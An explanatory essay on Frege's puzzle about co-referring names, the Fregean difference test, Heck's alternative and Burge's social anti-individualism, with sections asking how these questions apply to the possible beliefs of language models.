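# Belief contents, co-referring names and the beliefs of language models

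## The puzzle of two names for one thing

Frege's puzzle is a problem in the philosophy of language and mind about terms that refer to the same thing. A person can believe something under one term and doubt it under another without being illogical, because they have not realised that both terms refer to the same object. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in an 1892 article, "On Sense and Reference", and philosophers still disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that the person has two beliefs with different contents. Others hold that there is one content, which the person takes in two different ways. They also disagree about how much other speakers of the language contribute to what the person believes. The same questions now come up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text that people wrote.

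### Frege's two puzzles

Greek astronomy had two names for what looked like two stars. Hesperus appeared in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. Both are the planet Venus. Compare two sentences:

- Hesperus is Hesperus.
- Hesperus is Phosphorus.

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. Anyone can know by logic alone that Hesperus is Hesperus, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though both sentences are true because Venus is identical with itself. The two sentences plainly convey different information, which they should not do if a name contributes only the object it stands for, a view often associated with John Stuart Mill. Frege called this a difference in "cognitive value" and explained it by proposing that each name has a sense, a way of presenting its object, in addition to the object itself.

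The second puzzle concerns reports of what people believe. To believe something, as philosophers use the word, is to take it to be the case. This doesn't require much thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that most people believe they have heads but seldom think about it. The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, usually stated in English in the clause after "believes that". Many philosophers call such contents propositions and think of them as what sentences express, so that "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A term refers to the thing it stands for, and co-referring terms are different expressions that stand for the same thing, such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

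Ordinary logic allows a speaker to swap co-referring terms. Istanbul is Constantinople, so if Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, Constantinople does too. *Propositional attitude statements* (Taylor, 1998) uses an example about the Babylonian king Hammurabi and two names for Venus, Hesperus and Phosphorus. Suppose Hammurabi believed that Hesperus often rose in the evening, and took Phosphorus for another body that appeared only at dawn. Swapping the names leads from two true premises, that Hesperus is Phosphorus and that Hammurabi believed Hesperus often rose in the evening, to the seemingly false conclusion that he believed Phosphorus often rose in the evening.

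An opaque context is a place in a sentence where swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Some opaque contexts are easy to explain, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses two that the American philosopher W. V. Quine made familiar. In the first, "Istanbul" has eight letters and "Constantinople" does not, because the speaker is talking about the words, not the city. In the second, the painter Giorgione was so called because of his size. Giorgione was also Barbarelli, but it is false that Barbarelli was so called because of his size, since "so" now refers to the name "Barbarelli". Neither example violates the logic of identity. Belief reports are harder to explain because they contain no quotation marks and no visible "so". Some theories posit a hidden element that plays a similar role. Others deny that belief reports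 are opaque and try to explain why they seem to be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* supports this appearance with an argument about Lois Lane, the journalist in the Superman stories, who doesn't know that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent. She accepts the sentences "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the name "disquotation" to the principle that a speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. By this principle, Lois believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. If swapping the names were legitimate, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and her beliefs would contradict each other. But Lois only lacks a piece of information and has made no logical mistake.

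Under a companion principle, a speaker who does not assent to a sentence on reflection does not believe what it expresses. Lois, on reflection, does not assent to "Clark Kent is strong", so she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. If the names can be swapped, anyone reporting her beliefs is committed to a contradiction, that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong and that she does not. Kripke distinguished these two arguments in 1979 but did not endorse their conclusion. He blamed the everyday practice of reporting beliefs, not Mill's view of names.

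Lois does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, which explains why she would never say "Clark Kent is strong". But her ignorance does not explain how two true premises can lead to a false conclusion, because neither premise mentions what she knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the rule holds, Lois is not ignorant at all. She realises that Superman is Superman, so swapping one name lets us conclude that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

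### Reference, content and the truth of reports

These examples raise three separate questions: what a term refers to, what content a belief has, and when a report of someone's belief is true. Arguments about them often shift from one question to another.

There is agreement about what "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to. Both names stand for Venus, and they did so even when nobody knew it.

People in this dispute can agree that the names co-refer and still disagree about whether Hammurabi's belief about Hesperus could have the same content as his belief about Phosphorus. Part of the disagreement is over how finely to divide contents. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends an account on which the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the belief is true. The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 then appears to have the same content as the belief that the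 cosine of 0 is 1, since both are true in every possible world. Most philosophers find that too coarse and want contents with something like the structure of a sentence. But structure alone does not settle whether the two beliefs about Venus have the same content, because the part of the content that corresponds to the name could be either the planet itself or a way of thinking of it.

People who report someone's belief choose words for their audience, and they routinely use terms that the believer would not use and might not understand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preschool child named Davy finds a new teacher too strict. His mother can truly tell his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, although Davy does not know that she is Mexican. Similarly, if Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics,"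 his report may well be true even though Alice does not think of him as "I".

Intuitions about belief reports are indirect evidence about the contents of beliefs. If "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" sounds false, that may be because Lois lacks a belief with that content, or because the wording misleadingly suggests that she would put it that way herself. Frege's single solution to both of his puzzles is justified only if a difference between two belief reports reflects a difference in the cognitive value of the sentences inside them.

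### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of computations called layers. Each layer first copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "in" reflect "New" and "Orleans". It then runs each token's numbers through a small neural network. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce a longer text, the model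 picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

The model's weights, a very large set of adjustable values set by training, determine what the layers do to the numbers. In the main phase of training, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Repeating this over a large part of the internet produces a model that writes fluent text. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later training and to extra computation at the time of use. The weights normally stay fixed once people are using the model, but the activity, meaning the numbers that pass through the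 layers, is new for every input. Each conversation therefore starts from the same state, with no trace of earlier ones unless the surrounding software adds their text to the prompt.

This division resembles the one philosophers draw between lasting beliefs and passing judgements. A person who thinks plaid ties are hideous still believes it while asleep. Philosophers call this lasting belief dispositional, or standing. When the person sees a plaid tie and the thought comes to mind, they make a passing, or occurrent, judgement. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction to neural networks, where the weights would encode lasting attitudes and the activity would encode passing ones.

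Experiments give some support to both halves. Chalmers describes work in which researchers altered one middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower, which is odd if the researchers had changed a belief about where the tower stands. For passing states, he cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that learn to read information from internal activity, to identify which squares held black tiles. When they changed the activity from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is better evidence than the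 probes' success alone because it shows that the network uses the information.

Still, the beliefs of models resemble human beliefs only loosely. A model may rely on the prompt for much of what a person would remember. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine models on estimates they had reached in different ways, such as observing outcomes, reading a summary or being told a rate. According to the paper, the models held an answer without the evidence behind it, and re-read the text each time to work out how much weight to give that answer. The smaller models gave a summary as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64.

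It is also unclear whose beliefs these would be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let models reason for a while, split the same reasoning into separate continuations and compared the beliefs they could infer from each. The inferred beliefs shifted enough during reasoning that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running copy from those of the underlying model. This distinction matters for co-referring names because a model's weights could store the fact that two names refer to one person, while its computation in a particular conversation doesn't use that fact. A person can likewise know that two names co-refer without thinking of it at the time, and we wouldn't call that ignorance of the identity.

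### The two questions

Lois takes different attitudes to two sentences that she understands perfectly well. *Frege's theory of sense* defines a difference in cognitive significance by the possibility of such a split in a rational person. Under the difference test, the two sentences also express different contents for the thinker. Followers of Frege accept this further step, but Russellians, who hold that a name contributes only its bearer to content, reject it. Tyler Burge's anti-individualism, the thesis that what many mental states are depends partly on the thinker's physical and social surroundings, makes it harder to determine contents from an individual's responses alone.

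A language model might affirm something of a footballer under a nickname and deny it under the player's full legal name. The difference test applies to a rational thinker who understands both sentences, and it is an open question whether a model is such a thinker or has beliefs at all. Someone might still argue that models are the simpler case. On this view, a person's words and thoughts depend partly on a community of speakers, but no linguistic community fixes a model's states, so only the model's own pattern of responses can fix them.

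That premise is disputed. One reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, is that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writings it was trained on, much as people today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have meaning on an occasion only through a speaker's intentions, that models have no intentions of the right kind, and that deferring to other speakers cannot make up for the lack. Most of this debate is about a model's words, whereas the premise was about its states. *Technohybridism* (2026) mentions accounts on which a system's outputs can have content even though the system has no mental states.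 If one of those accounts is right, human speakers could settle whom the footballer's nickname refers to in a model's output without settling whether the model believes anything about the player.

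## The Fregean view: different attitudes show different contents

The Fregean case for giving Lois Lane's two sentences different contents relies on the difference test. The difference in attitude can affect what someone does. *Solving Frege’s Puzzle* (Heck 2012) gives the example of Sally, a reader obsessed with the novelist Rosamond Smith, who does not know that Smith is a pen name of Joyce Carol Oates. When Sally sees a sign for a book signing with Oates, she does not rush in for an autograph. She accepts "Oates is signing books today" and doubts "Smith is signing books today".

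### The difference test

Frege stated a version of the test in a short survey of his logical doctrines, probably from 1906. He considered pairs of sentences where anyone who recognises either as true must at once recognise the other as true. Speaks (2013), in *Individuating Fregean sense*, takes Frege to have held that sentences are related in this way exactly when they have the same sense. If so, two sentences differ in sense whenever someone could accept one without accepting the other. Sander (2016), in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit*, argues instead that Frege's official criterion was the purely logical one he gave in a letter to the philosopher Edmund Husserl in December 1906, and that his remarks about what people would accept only illustrate it.

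The usual modern formulation comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who called it the Intuitive Criterion of Difference in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Branquinho (1992), in *Direct Reference, Cognitive Significance and Fregean Sense*, summarises it as the claim that nobody can coherently take different or conflicting attitudes to the same thought. "Thought" is Frege's word for the content of a complete sentence. With its conditions written out, the test is that two sentences express different contents for a thinker if, at one time, that thinker can:

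- understand both sentences,
- be rational and attentive,
- accept one of the sentences, and
- reject the other or suspend judgement about it.

The limit to one thinker matters because two people may disagree. If Sally doubts that Smith is signing books and the bookseller is sure that he is, they could be taking opposite attitudes to the same content. The limit to one time matters because people change their minds. Sally may doubt at noon that the shop is open and accept it at one o'clock because she has seen someone go in. Evans imposed both limits. Branquinho tries to relax the second for cases where the thinker has kept the earlier attitude.

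Understanding matters because someone who knows no German can be unsure whether two German sentences are both true, even if they mean the same. It is harder to say how fully the person must understand the sentences, especially for pairs of synonyms. The demand for rationality excludes slips, since, as Speaks points out, people who are drunk, tired or distracted make mistakes about very simple things. A person who has forgotten how a long sentence began may doubt it although she has just accepted a reworded version. Her lapse explains the doubt, so it is not evidence that the two sentences have different contents.

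### From two attitudes to two contents

Applied to Sally, the argument runs as follows.

1. At one time, Sally understands "Oates is signing books today" and "Smith is signing books today". She accepts the first and doubts the second.
2. Someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes its content. Someone who understands a sentence and doubts it doubts its content.
3. So Sally believes the content of the first sentence and doubts the content of the second.
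4. Nobody who is rational and attentive believes and doubts the same content at the same time.
5. Sally is rational and attentive.
6. So the two sentences have different contents for her.
7. The content of a sentence depends only on the contents of its parts and the way they fit together, and these two sentences differ only in the name.
8. So the two names contribute different contents, although they stand for the same woman.

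The last two steps make senses components of content. If "Smith" contributed only Oates herself, "Oates" would contribute the same thing. Fregeans conclude that each name contributes a sense, which is a way of thinking of her. Heck explains why the difference has to lie in the parts of a content and not only in the whole. Suppose someone believes that Mark Twain was taller than George Orwell and that Orwell was taller than Oates. She can conclude that Twain was taller than Oates only if she thinks of Orwell in the same way both times. If ways of thinking belonged only to whole beliefs, we could not tell from them whether she does.

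Russellians mostly object to step 4. Branquinho separates it from a weaker principle that is easy to confuse with it. The weaker principle is that if p and q are the same content, any rational thinker who grasps them has exactly the same attitudes to p as to q at any given time. This follows from the logical law that identical things share all their properties, so Russellians can accept it. The weaker principle would show a difference in content only if Sally did not believe what "Smith is signing books today" expresses. On the theory of Nathan Salmon, a prominent Russellian, she does believe it, because she believes the same content when she reads the sign about Oates.

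Step 4 is stronger, since it implies that a rational thinker never has conflicting attitudes, such as belief and disbelief, toward the same content. Logic alone doesn't guarantee this, and Salmon's theory allows exceptions. Branquinho defends Step 4 by appealing to our ordinary judgements about which attitudes conflict. This is unlikely to persuade someone who already thinks Sally takes one content in two ways. A better defence starts from the reasons for attributing contents to people.

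### What contents have to explain

Heck begins with a theory that nobody holds, on which the content of a belief is just its truth-value. Everyone has at least one true belief and one false one, so on this theory everyone would believe everything. Heck objects that such beliefs could not explain why one person behaves differently from another. Heck thinks this is a better objection than saying that the theory makes nonsense of ordinary belief reports, because everyday talk about belief may not match the psychological facts. Heck then asks whether the same objection works against a simple Russellian theory, on which believing is just standing in a relation to a content, and a name contributes only its bearer to that content.

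Sally's behaviour suggests that the two sentences have different contents. She wants Smith's autograph, and she would go into the shop if she believed that Smith was there. The natural explanation of why she walks past is that she does not believe this. According to the simple theory, however, she does believe it, since she believes that Oates is there. She then has both the desire and the belief that should send her in, which leaves her walking past unexplained. If the contents differ, the natural explanation is correct. It also predicts that she would go in if the bookseller told her "Rosamond Smith is inside", because she would gain a belief she had lacked.

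In Heck's main example, Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but is not personally affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died. Fred is very fond of Clemens, an eccentric neighbour, and is distraught. He does not know that "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name. Anyone would explain Fred's distress by saying that he has just come to believe that Clemens is dead. A simple Russellian could accept this explanation if Fred had not opened the paper that morning, but it would be very strange if reading an obituary of Twain made the explanation false.

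One possible reply in defence of the simple theory, once proposed by the American philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor, is that psychological laws have exceptions and cases like Fred's are among them. Heck answers that people discover identities all the time. Heck once saw, through a window, a cat that looked very much like Joe, an indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe. If such cases are exceptions, psychology cannot explain how we recognise things. Fodor later gave up the proposal.

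A more promising reply is that Fred acquired a new, descriptive belief, that his eccentric neighbour had died. Heck adapts this reply from the philosopher David Braun's work on belief reports and asks how Fred arrived at the belief. Presumably he already knew that Clemens was his neighbour, learned from the grocer that Clemens had died, and put the two together. But on the simple theory, Fred had believed both things since the morning, when he read about Twain, so the reply does not solve the original problem. Heck shows that the same problem arises if the new belief is that the person named "Sam Clemens" has died, or that Clemens is both dead and Fred's neighbour.

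This exchange shows that contents also determine what it is rational to infer. After reading the paper, Fred believes that Twain has died and that Clemens is his neighbour. It would be unreasonable for him to conclude that his neighbour has died, even though the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The grocer's news makes the conclusion reasonable. According to Heck, Frege meant his notion of sense to draw this distinction between reasonable and unreasonable inferences. An argument equivocates if it uses a term in two ways, and for Frege, an argument does not equivocate on a term that keeps the same sense throughout.

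Heck illustrates the difference with two bad arguments. Suppose a thinker believes that Clemens's death would upset Martha, and sees that she is upset. Concluding that Clemens has died is a common and understandable fallacy. Now suppose the thinker believes only that Twain's death would upset her. Although the two names refer to the same person, concluding from her distress that Clemens has died is barely intelligible as reasoning unless the thinker believes that Twain is Clemens.

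The Fregean has a good reason to accept step 4, based on the role of content in inference. If contents settle what it is rational to infer, then someone who believes and doubts the same content has a conflict that she could find by thinking. Sally would find no conflict however long she thought, because to discover her mistake she would have to learn something about the literary world.

Heck nevertheless does not draw the Fregean conclusion. Fred must have two beliefs, one that he would express with "Twain" and one with "Clemens", but Heck argues that they can have the same content. They differ in what Heck calls their formal relations to Fred's other beliefs. Two beliefs are formally related when the thinker can rely on their being about the same object without a further premise. Fred's belief that Clemens has died is related in this way to his belief that Clemens is his neighbour, but his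 belief that Twain has died is not. Heck points out that Frege's own explanation depends only on whether senses are the same or different. It would not change if Fred's senses for the two names were swapped. Anything else that linked and separated his beliefs in the same way could therefore replace sense.

The Fregean can answer that something must determine which beliefs are formally related. If their content doesn't, something like the grammar of an inner language may, and then Fred's behaviour no longer seems to depend on what he believes. Heck replies that psychology can refer to these relations and leave their implementation in the mind to a lower-level theory. A related worry is that, on this view, we can predict very little about what a man will do if we know only that he has a belief with the content that Twain has died. Heck responds that predicting behaviour from any single belief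 also requires knowing the person's other beliefs and desires, but "would not be shocked" if Frege won on this point in the end.

Heck makes a strong case that Fred's belief about Twain's death and his belief about Clemens's death are different beliefs. To conclude that they have different contents, the Fregean also needs the premise that any difference that matters to psychological explanation is a difference in content. The examples alone do not establish this premise, though it is natural, since we usually explain what people do by saying what they think and want. Heck's alternative explains the examples without it.

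### What the test does not settle

The test gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a difference in content, so two sentences may differ in content even when no rational person could accept one and doubt the other. Branquinho gives the example of "1038 + 3456 = 4494" and "(1039 − 1) + 3456 = 4494". Arguably anyone who grasps both will accept both or neither, but only the second contains a subtraction, so a Fregean may still count them as different thoughts. Speaks mentions a similar problem with sentences that are obvious to everyone who understands them. No rational person would doubt either "all cats are cats" or "two is less than three", but they plainly differ in content.

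We also can't use the test to find out what a sense is, because it is compatible with more than one account. Sally's way of thinking of Smith might be a description, such as "the author of these thrillers", or a body of information that she has gathered from Smith's books, which is about Oates because Oates is its source. Branquinho observes that Frege never settled how a sense determines what it is a sense of. Readers often assume that he had descriptions in mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Evans with showing that a Fregean need not take senses to be descriptions, and that some senses can depend on a more direct relation, such as seeing the object.

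Speaks goes further and argues that the test cannot by itself tell us whether two senses differ. To show that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense for us, who know that both name Venus, we usually imagine an ancient astronomer who accepts "Hesperus is Hesperus" and doubts "Hesperus is Phosphorus". His doubt is relevant only if the sentences have the same sense for him as for us. We therefore need a way of telling when senses are the same before we can use the test to show that they differ.

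A Fregean could respond by applying the test only to a thinker's own sentences at the time she considers them, as with Sally. Speaks objects that the thinker must then be rational and attentive enough never to accept one of two sentences with the same sense while doubting the other. No actual person meets that standard. If we lower it, a Russellian can say that the two sentences about the book signing have the same sense and that Sally falls short of the ideal. To rule this out, the Fregean would have to assume that the sentences differ in sense, which the test was supposed to show.

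I would expect a Fregean to reply that we can judge Sally's rationality without any theory of sense.

Unlike someone who is drunk or distracted, Sally has misread nothing and made no error in reasoning, and her doubt obviously comes from something nobody has told her. This answer does not turn the test into a definition of difference in sense, and Speaks is right that Fregeans still have to say directly what senses are. But Sally's case is still evidence that a theory of content has to explain.

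### Whether two people can share a content

Critics also object that the Fregean divides contents so finely that no two people ever share one. To guarantee that no rational thinker takes different attitudes to one content, as the Fregean test requires, a theory has to find a difference in content wherever she could rationally hold one belief without the other. Heck argues that the only theory with a chance of doing this is a radical holism, on which every inference that a person would draw from a belief helps to fix its content. But no two people draw all the same inferences. On this view, if Sally has read all of Smith's novels and her friend has read one, they could not both believe that Smith writes well.

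Holism causes trouble even within one person's psychology. We want to say that Fred would still have been upset if he had never believed that Clemens once lived in Missouri, because he would still have believed that Clemens was his neighbour. Heck points out that, on the holistic theory, Fred would instead have had a different belief that he expressed in the same words, so the explanation of his grief would not apply.

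Fregeans can first reply that the test applies only to one thinker at one time, so it does not imply that Sally's and her friend's beliefs differ in content just because the two know different things about Smith. This is correct, but it does not explain what would make the contents the same.

A second reply is that only a few inferences fix a content. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that to have a concept, a thinker need only meet certain basic conditions. For the concept expressed by "or", she must find a few simple inferences compelling, such as the one from "it is raining" to "it is raining or snowing". People with very different opinions can all meet that condition. Heck responds by imagining a language with two words for "or" that obey the same rules. Proving that the words are equivalent takes some thought, so a speaker might accept a sentence with one word and not the corresponding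 sentence with the other. The difference test then assigns the two sentences different contents, although they have the same content by Peacocke's standard. The Fregean could say that this speaker has an incomplete grasp of the concept. Heck answers that there would then be more to a belief than its content, which is what the Russellian says about Fred.

The third reply is to accept that senses often vary from person to person. Branquinho notes that a speaker and a hearer may attach different senses to the same sentence. Frege's puzzle arises within one mind, so this does not undermine his solution. Variation between one person's own uses of a name is much more damaging, and Speaks argues that it is hard to avoid. The argument assumes that two uses of a name share a sense whenever one speaker can use the name to report truly what the other said. In a case of Kripke's, a man wrongly thinks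 that one name belongs to two people, so he has two senses for it. A better-informed friend can use the name to report his remarks about either supposed person, so the friend's own uses must differ in sense too.

We can imagine a confused speaker of this kind for almost any name, so almost any two uses of a name would differ in sense. The two uses of "Hesperus" in "Hesperus is Hesperus" would then differ in sense, just as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do, and the Fregean could no longer explain why only "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative. A Fregean can avoid this result by denying that true reports require a shared sense, but then needs another account of when two uses of a name have the same sense.

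## Burge's view: a community helps fix what a person believes

If two people can share a content while believing different things about its subject, something besides their beliefs must connect them. The American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that this connection is partly social, because the two people belong to a community in which their words have an established use. Burge rejects individualism, the view that what a person thinks depends only on facts about that person, such as experiences, behaviour and the workings of the brain. His own view, anti-individualism, helps explain how people share contents, but it also limits what the difference test can show.

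### The arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argues against individualism with a three-step thought experiment. It begins with a patient who is rational, generally competent in English and has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

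The second step keeps the patient as he is and changes the people around him. From birth until he first reports his fear, his body and his experiences are exactly the same. He hears and says the same words, and he is just as ready to agree with "I have arthritis in the thigh". In both versions he picked up the word from casual conversation or reading, and nobody corrected him. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

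In the third step, Burge argues that the patient in the imagined community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and probably has no beliefs that we could report using our word "arthritis". Neither his word "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. Philosophers often call the broader class of ailments "tharthritis". The patient correctly believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh. The same sentence therefore expresses a false belief in one community and a true one in the other.

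Since the patient's own history is the same in both cases, Burge concludes that the difference in content comes from the patient's social surroundings. The doctor's answer can't explain the difference, because the comparison ends before the doctor gives it. Burge remarks that the patient could have died as he voiced his fear.

Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that Burge's argument is not a deductive proof. An individualist can describe the third step differently without contradicting the first two. Burge claims that his description is the natural one, and that accepting an alternative means reinterpreting much of what people say.

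### Why the position of the word matters

Burge specifies that "arthritis" has an "oblique occurrence" in our reports of the beliefs that the patient lacks, which is his term for a word's occurrence in an opaque context. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) holds that words in this position specify how a person thinks of things, and therefore the content of the person's beliefs.

Without this restriction, the argument would show much less. Suppose that Alfred looks at an apple and correctly believes that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, he would have been wrong, although nothing in him would have changed. Burge thinks that we learn little about the mind from this, because Alfred would have applied the same content to another apple. An individualist could say the same about the patient if "arthritis" only picked out the disease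 that his belief was about. But if the word helps to specify how he thinks, then a belief that we have to report with a different word may have a different content.

To show that the content differs, Burge points out that the words we could use to report the patient's beliefs in the two communities do not apply to the same ailments. The argument therefore uses opaque contexts to connect words with contents, and it tells two contents apart by what the words apply to. It does not use the difference test. The patient accepts the same sentences in both communities, so comparing his responses would not reveal that his beliefs differ.

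In *Other Bodies*, Burge extends the argument to physical surroundings, using an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, which Putnam calls XYZ. Adam lives on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. Both say "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." Putnam had concluded that their words apply to different liquids, and Burge argues that their thoughts differ too.

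Burge gives two reasons for thinking that Adam's counterpart has no thoughts about water. The counterpart has never come across water or met anyone who has, and his language has no word that translates ours, so he has had none of the normal means of acquiring the concept. And if he did have thoughts about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, although he formed them just as sensibly as Adam formed his. The second reason applies equally to the patient in the imagined community. If he had our concept of arthritis there, he would be wrong about his thigh even though he used the word exactly as his doctor did.

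### Doubting what a sofa is

Burge also applies his view to people with a good grasp of their own language, unlike the patient, who could have corrected the mistake by checking any dictionary. He presents such a case in *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986). As Sawyer describes it, a man called A uses the word "sofa" reliably and knows the usual truisms, for example that sofas are pieces of furniture for sitting on. He comes to suspect that the truisms are wrong and that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts. He proposes reasonable tests of this theory and is willing to carry them out.

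Burge then imagines B, who has the same internal history in a different place. The things there that look like sofas really are works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse under a person's weight. Sawyer calls them "safos". B assumes that the people around him take these objects for furniture, and he starts to doubt that they are furniture. He is right about the objects, and his mistake is about what other people think of them. A knows what other people think of sofas but is wrong about the sofas themselves. The two men are physically indistinguishable, yet they have different beliefs.

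A's doubt also separates the concept of a sofa from its definition. He accepts that sofas are sofas but doubts that sofas are furniture for sitting on. He understands both sentences and reasons correctly, so by the difference test the two sentences have different contents for him, even though the definition is correct.

Burge explains how such a doubt can be rational by describing where definitions come from. Speakers reflect on typical examples and look for a description that fits them, and the one that the most competent speakers agree on gives the word's conventional meaning. But that description may not fit the examples. A dictionary that defined whales as very large fish might have reported usage accurately and still been wrong about whales. So someone who knows the accepted definition perfectly well can still ask whether it is true.

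So a community does not simply decide what its members think. Burge writes that social practices are often "not the final arbiter". Sawyer goes further and argues that all of Burge's cases are united by the principle that the things a concept refers to help make it the concept it is. One might then doubt that the sofa case supports a social thesis, since both the objects and the use of the word differ between the two places. Sawyer replies that the label "social" matters less than how widely the argument applies. According to Burge, the argument works for any notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties.

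### Doubts about synonyms

The American philosopher Benson Mates had argued in 1950 that people can even doubt whether synonyms are interchangeable. McCullagh (2018), in *Interpretative Modesty*, discusses a version with the words "doctor" and "physician". Compare:

- Some people doubt that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that physicians are happy.
- Some people doubt that whoever believes that doctors are happy believes that doctors are happy.

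The first sentence seems true and the second false, though they differ only in one synonym. If that is right, two words can be synonymous by any ordinary standard and still contribute differently to a report of what someone doubts or believes.

Burge defended this kind of argument in *Belief and Synonymy* (1978), and McCullagh picks out two of his considerations. First, very cautious people, who infer only trivialities about what others believe, would doubt the generalisation about doctors and physicians but would have no reason to doubt a truth of logic. Second, "All doctors are doctors" and "All doctors are physicians" differ in logical form, which can matter even in simple belief reports. The first sentence is true whatever "doctor" means, but one has to know something about the two words to see that the second is true.

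Kripke was not persuaded, because he thought that anyone who assents to "Doctors are happy" but not to "Physicians are happy" must be confused about the words or concepts, so we cannot infer that person's beliefs from the sentences. McCullagh agrees, but replies that Mates's first sentence is about somebody else, an observer who takes the confused speaker at face value. The observer may be wrong to do so, but still has the doubt. Kripke tentatively suggested that the observer is confused as well. McCullagh answers that a third person could then take the observer at face value, and the same problem would arise with the third person. To avoid it entirely, Kripke would have to say that all these interpreters are conceptually confused. McCullagh finds this implausible, because a person can use a word competently and still have false beliefs about what competent use requires.

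However, some doubts about synonyms reveal little about the doubter's concepts. Segal (2003), in *Ignorance of Meaning*, discusses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A man uses "begin" and "commence" as synonyms until the linguist Noam Chomsky tells him, falsely, that he has found a case to which only one of them applies. The man cannot think what the case might be, but he trusts Chomsky and so rationally doubts that the words always apply to the same cases. The words still seem to have the same content for him. Segal responds by restricting the difference test to typical cases, where people's judgements reflect their own concepts and not somebody else's authority. A's doubt about sofas would still count, because it arises from his own thinking about sofas.

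Burge's position on synonyms also lets him say that the patient in the arthritis case believes he has arthritis in his thigh, while rejecting the absurd claim that the patient believes he has an inflammation of the joints there. If "arthritis" and its definition were always interchangeable, accepting the first report would commit Burge to the second.

### Differences within and between thinkers

Burge therefore treats a split in one person's attitudes as evidence that the person has two contents. In *Other Bodies*, he connects this with the purpose of belief reports, which is to describe a person's perspective so that we can explain what the person does and judge how rational it is. So he distinguishes a kind of stuff from the ways people think of it, and allows that "water" and "H2O" may express different ways of thinking of the same stuff.

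The same evidence does not show that two people have different concepts. The patient accepts "I have arthritis in my thigh" and the doctor rejects it, but on Burge's view they share the concept of arthritis, because otherwise the doctor would not be denying what the patient had said. The results of the three comparisons are as follows.

| Comparison | Responses to sentences | Contents, according to Burge |
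|---|---|---|
| The patient's "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" | Different | Different |
| The patient's "arthritis" and the doctor's | Different | Same |
| The patient's "arthritis" in the two communities | Same | Different |

For Burge, a difference in content depends partly on things other than the thinker's attitudes, though a split in those attitudes can reveal it. In the last row, the patient responds the same way in both communities but believes different things, so his responses alone don't fix the contents of his beliefs. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), a handout of quotations, includes Burge's later statement that many mental states are what they are partly because of "relations between the individual in those states and a wider reality".

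The community only partly fixes what a person believes, and the thinker contributes too. The patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, and we would not credit him with the concept if he thought that arthritis was a kind of hat. Burge says in *Other Bodies* that Adam and his counterpart meet socially accepted standards for using their words, and that beliefs about particular samples, the thinker's own or other people's, help connect a word with what it stands for. But to find out what a person believes, we typically also need to know what the words mean in the community and what they apply to.

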